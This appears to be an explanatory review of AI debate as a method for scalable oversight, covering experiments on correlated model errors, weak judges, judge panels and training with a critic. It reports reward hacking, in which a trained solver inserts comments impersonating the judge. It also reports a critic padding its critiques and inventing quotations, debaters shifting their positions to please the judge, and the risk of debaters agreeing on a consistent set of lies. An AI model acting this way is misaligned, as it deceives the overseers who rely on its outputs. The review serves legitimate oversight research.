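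Firms compete because each wants the contract, whereas AI debaters compete only because developers reward or instruct them to. Carro and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters, without further training. They had to tell each debater to keep a consistent position, because developers train such models to be truthful and the two might otherwise have ended up saying the same thing in different words. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, since the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

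### Shared errors

Two copies of a model are likely to have the same blind spots, so both debaters may miss a fault that their answers share. A debater that did notice the fault could gain by pointing it out, unlike the two engine makers with the cracking alloy.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

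People seem to err more independently. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

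$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On one set of questions, the nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes were about as informative as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one if their errors had been independent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A judge who must choose one of the debaters' original answers cannot get a problem right if all the debaters got it wrong.

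For a pair of debaters, the accuracy of each may matter more than how different they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (not the ρ used for stability), both accept it with probability

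$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 percent, while keeping it at 0.36 and improving both models so that each accepts 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading their judgments from their activations. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. By another method, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

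An AI judge can have the same blind spots as the debaters. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

But these studies measured models answering separately, and a debater rewarded for finding mistakes might notice one it would have made itself. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to help the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on coding and logic problems, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

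## Experiments on whether debate helps weaker judges

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they can check but the judge can't easily work out. In the standard experiment, two AI models or two people argue for different answers, and a weaker model or a non-expert picks an answer. Some experimenters weaken the judge by hiding a text that the debaters have read. Others show the judge everything and rely on the debaters being more skilled.

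Researchers usually compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy without help and after consultancy, where one expert argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. A gain over the unaided judge may come simply from hearing an expert, so a gain over consultancy is better evidence that the rival made a difference.

### Judges who could not see the text

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), with longer debates between people who had read a passage that the judge had not. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy.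 Many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between AIs raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent and that of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 percent. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on questions about passages hidden from the judge, and on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate generally did better than consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

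Debate suits tasks where the passage is hidden from the judge, because debaters can quote it as evidence. If the judge can trust the quotations, a dishonest debater gains little by leaving out an awkward sentence, since the rival can supply it. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the material but can't tell a sound step from an unsound one, and quotations don't provide that ability. Judges without the passage also start close to guessing, so they have more to gain. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the early gains came from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning.

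### What the consultant may argue

In many of these experiments, researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would then be right 50 percent of the time, however good the consultant was. If the consultant could instead choose which answer to defend, and chose correctly 80 percent of the time, the same judge would be right 80 percent of the time. A debate that produced 70 percent accuracy would therefore look much better than the first kind of consultancy but worse than the second.

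Assigning a model wrong answers to argue for is a reasonable way to test what happens if a model is deceptive, but a poor way to tell whether debate would improve on a model that is usually honest. Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from this choice of baseline.

### A critic for code and logic problems

Elasky and colleagues had the consultant, a stronger model, propose its own solution and defend it. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model saw the problem and the arguments and judged whether the solution was right.

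They scored the judge with a measure called macro-F1, because accuracy can reward a judge who approves everything. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong," let *P* be the share of those verdicts that are correct, and *R* the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro-F1 is the average for the two verdicts. If 70 percent of solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 70 percent accurate. Its *F*₁ is 0.82 for "right" and 0 for "wrong," so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

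| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in debate that the judge checked itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points | 31% |
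| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% |

The judges that benefited from debate all had a critic that recognized wrong answers better than they did, and they regularly checked what it said. On a logic puzzle, for example, a critic might point out that the proposed rule did not fit one of the grids, and the judge could test the rule on that grid. The judges' own ability to solve the problems does not explain which of them benefited. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve more than half of its problems and gained almost nothing.

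The judges that debate did not help did less of their own checking when a critic was present. Under consultancy, gpt-oss-20B ran its own check in 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In debate, the share fell to 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The Air Force's tanker evaluators made a similar mistake when they accepted Northrop's promise to fix a problem without establishing that the fix would work.

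Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, by 7 to 10 points. The share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique would have worked about as well and taken less effort.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking also coincided in every pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, mostly because the judge did better under consultancy.

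### People and AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and eight AI models on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement. In the basic debate condition, they then read three short turns from each of two AI debaters and chose again.

Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance, though participants became more confident. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4 percent, but the sample was too small to rule out guessing.

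AI judges reading the same kind of debate had mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. All the AI judges were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so a participant would have done better to ask an AI judge directly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the researchers recruited them so that about half began with a false belief about the subject.

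These results seem to contradict Khan's, in which AI judges gained 28 points from debate. Carro and colleagues attribute the difference to what the judges already knew. Khan's judges could not have known what was in the hidden passage. In the newer experiment, most of the facts were probably in the AI judges' training data. Those judges therefore began with high accuracy, and debaters could easily talk them out of a right answer.

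The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the subject before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, when it started with the true belief, and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent when it started with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, with its accuracy rising from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it started with the false belief. But the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so some may have been playing the assigned role rather than failing to learn.

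### Panels of judges

Combining several people's votes was more accurate than relying on individual judgment. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the voter's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all judges. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

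Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer during discussion 25.8 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned a right answer 18.7 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8 percent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These results fit the evidence that copies of a model share errors, but the judges in mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so mixing models may not explain the whole gain.

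### Debaters who argue against their own view

Debate depends partly on lies being harder to defend than the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested a related idea on questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent views. The models then debated each other, each arguing both sides, before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

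All four models won more often when they defended the position they had originally taken. This supports the premise of debate, but only for what a model believes rather than what is true, because nobody could score the judge's accuracy. If a model believed something false, the same advantage would help the wrong side.

Good arguments were not a reliable sign of sincerity either. When another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever debater argued for it. The judge's own opinion, or one side being easier to defend, probably affected the verdicts more than the debate did.

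The researchers sometimes described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor. A contractor does much the same when it offers an unnecessarily high top speed because the buyer asked for it.

### Stronger and weaker judges

The weakest judges, who most need help from a debate, may also find it hardest to follow. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 graduate-level and expert questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Their main judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The judges answered 19.6 percent of the questions correctly on their own, 49.2 percent after a debate, and 57.0 percent after reading separate arguments from two consultants who never responded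 to each other.

Judges' accuracy rose from 19.6 to 49.2 percent, but tossing a coin between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. The debaters had narrowed several options to two, and the judges apparently could not tell which of the two was right. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini was right 64 or 69 percent of the time on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, depending on which models debated, but only 35 or 33 percent of the time on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

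A judge who always sided with the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, so knowing each model's track record would have helped these judges more than the arguments did. A buyer uses contractors' past performance in the same way, but has to collect that information beforehand.

Jiang and colleagues also had the two models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed, and let them change their answers. Judges were then right 62.1 percent of the time. But the models almost always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those 607 cases, so the method would give little protection against two models that agreed on a lie. In a separate comparison using one pair of debaters, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while debate was ahead by about 3 points for the stronger ones.

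Joshua Engels and colleagues examined the effect of a growing gap in ability more directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had weaker models try to oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, and measured the gap on the Elo scale, on which a chess player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent in the other games, which included finding hidden flaws in code. Success means something different in each game, so the figures don't prove that debate is the best method. But as Elasky and colleagues point out, success fell in all four games as the stronger model improved.

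The size of the gap between judge and debater can't be the whole explanation. Human judges had perhaps the largest gap in Carro's experiment and gained the most, while Gemma, another weak judge, became much worse. In the pairs where Elasky's critics helped, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it. These judges could check a specific objection once someone had found it, even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves. When a judge can't check objections, it isn't obvious how a more capable debater would help.

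### Training a model with a critic

In all these experiments, the researchers used models they had not trained to win the debates. During training, a model has many chances to learn what its judge will wrongly accept, and exploiting those errors is known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent it. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself.

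Without a critic, the model played "Alice" and wrote a solution, and the judge voted on it eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favor. With a critic, a second copy of the model, "Bob," wrote a short critique before the vote and received the rest of the reward. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Training improved both roles together, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

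Without Bob, the critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, she did so in about 90 percent of her solutions. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as her rewards rose. With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without him. The stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

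Judges can be swayed by the length, order and style of arguments. In early trials, Bob, the critic, wrote longer and longer critiques until he won almost every time. The researchers then penalized him for exceeding a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, Bob often invented quotations or claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge. With the ordinary judge, a reply had made no difference, which agrees with Elasky's finding about rebuttals. A reply is probably most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect it.

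Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob, the critic model, to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from its verdicts. If so, the judge kept Bob from becoming as useful a critic as it could have been.

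Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the task. Wells's team used easier problems that its model had already nearly mastered, and limited the length of the model's reasoning to make them harder. Neither experiment shows what would happen on questions without a definite answer.

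### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers have tested AI models on choosing which research to pursue, but so far without debate. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 experiment proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to predict which one in each pair the researcher preferred.

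Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time with maximum reasoning effort and 48 percent with little. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 was also the only model that improved with more reasoning effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

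The experts were not very reliable judges either. Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement was no better overall, but it reached 68 percent when the first researcher was strongly confident. The 77 percent figure comes from the clearest cases, because Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

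The models did badly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. They used this easy criterion instead of judging which research was worth doing. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points.

The answers counted as correct in TASTE are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. The Pentagon likewise paid more for higher-rated proposals without tracking whether they turned out better. A critic might still help by pointing out a confounded experiment or a deliverable that the method can't produce. But Elasky's critics helped only when they were better than the judge at recognizing a wrong answer, and the models tested on TASTE have shown little ability to spot the weaker proposal.
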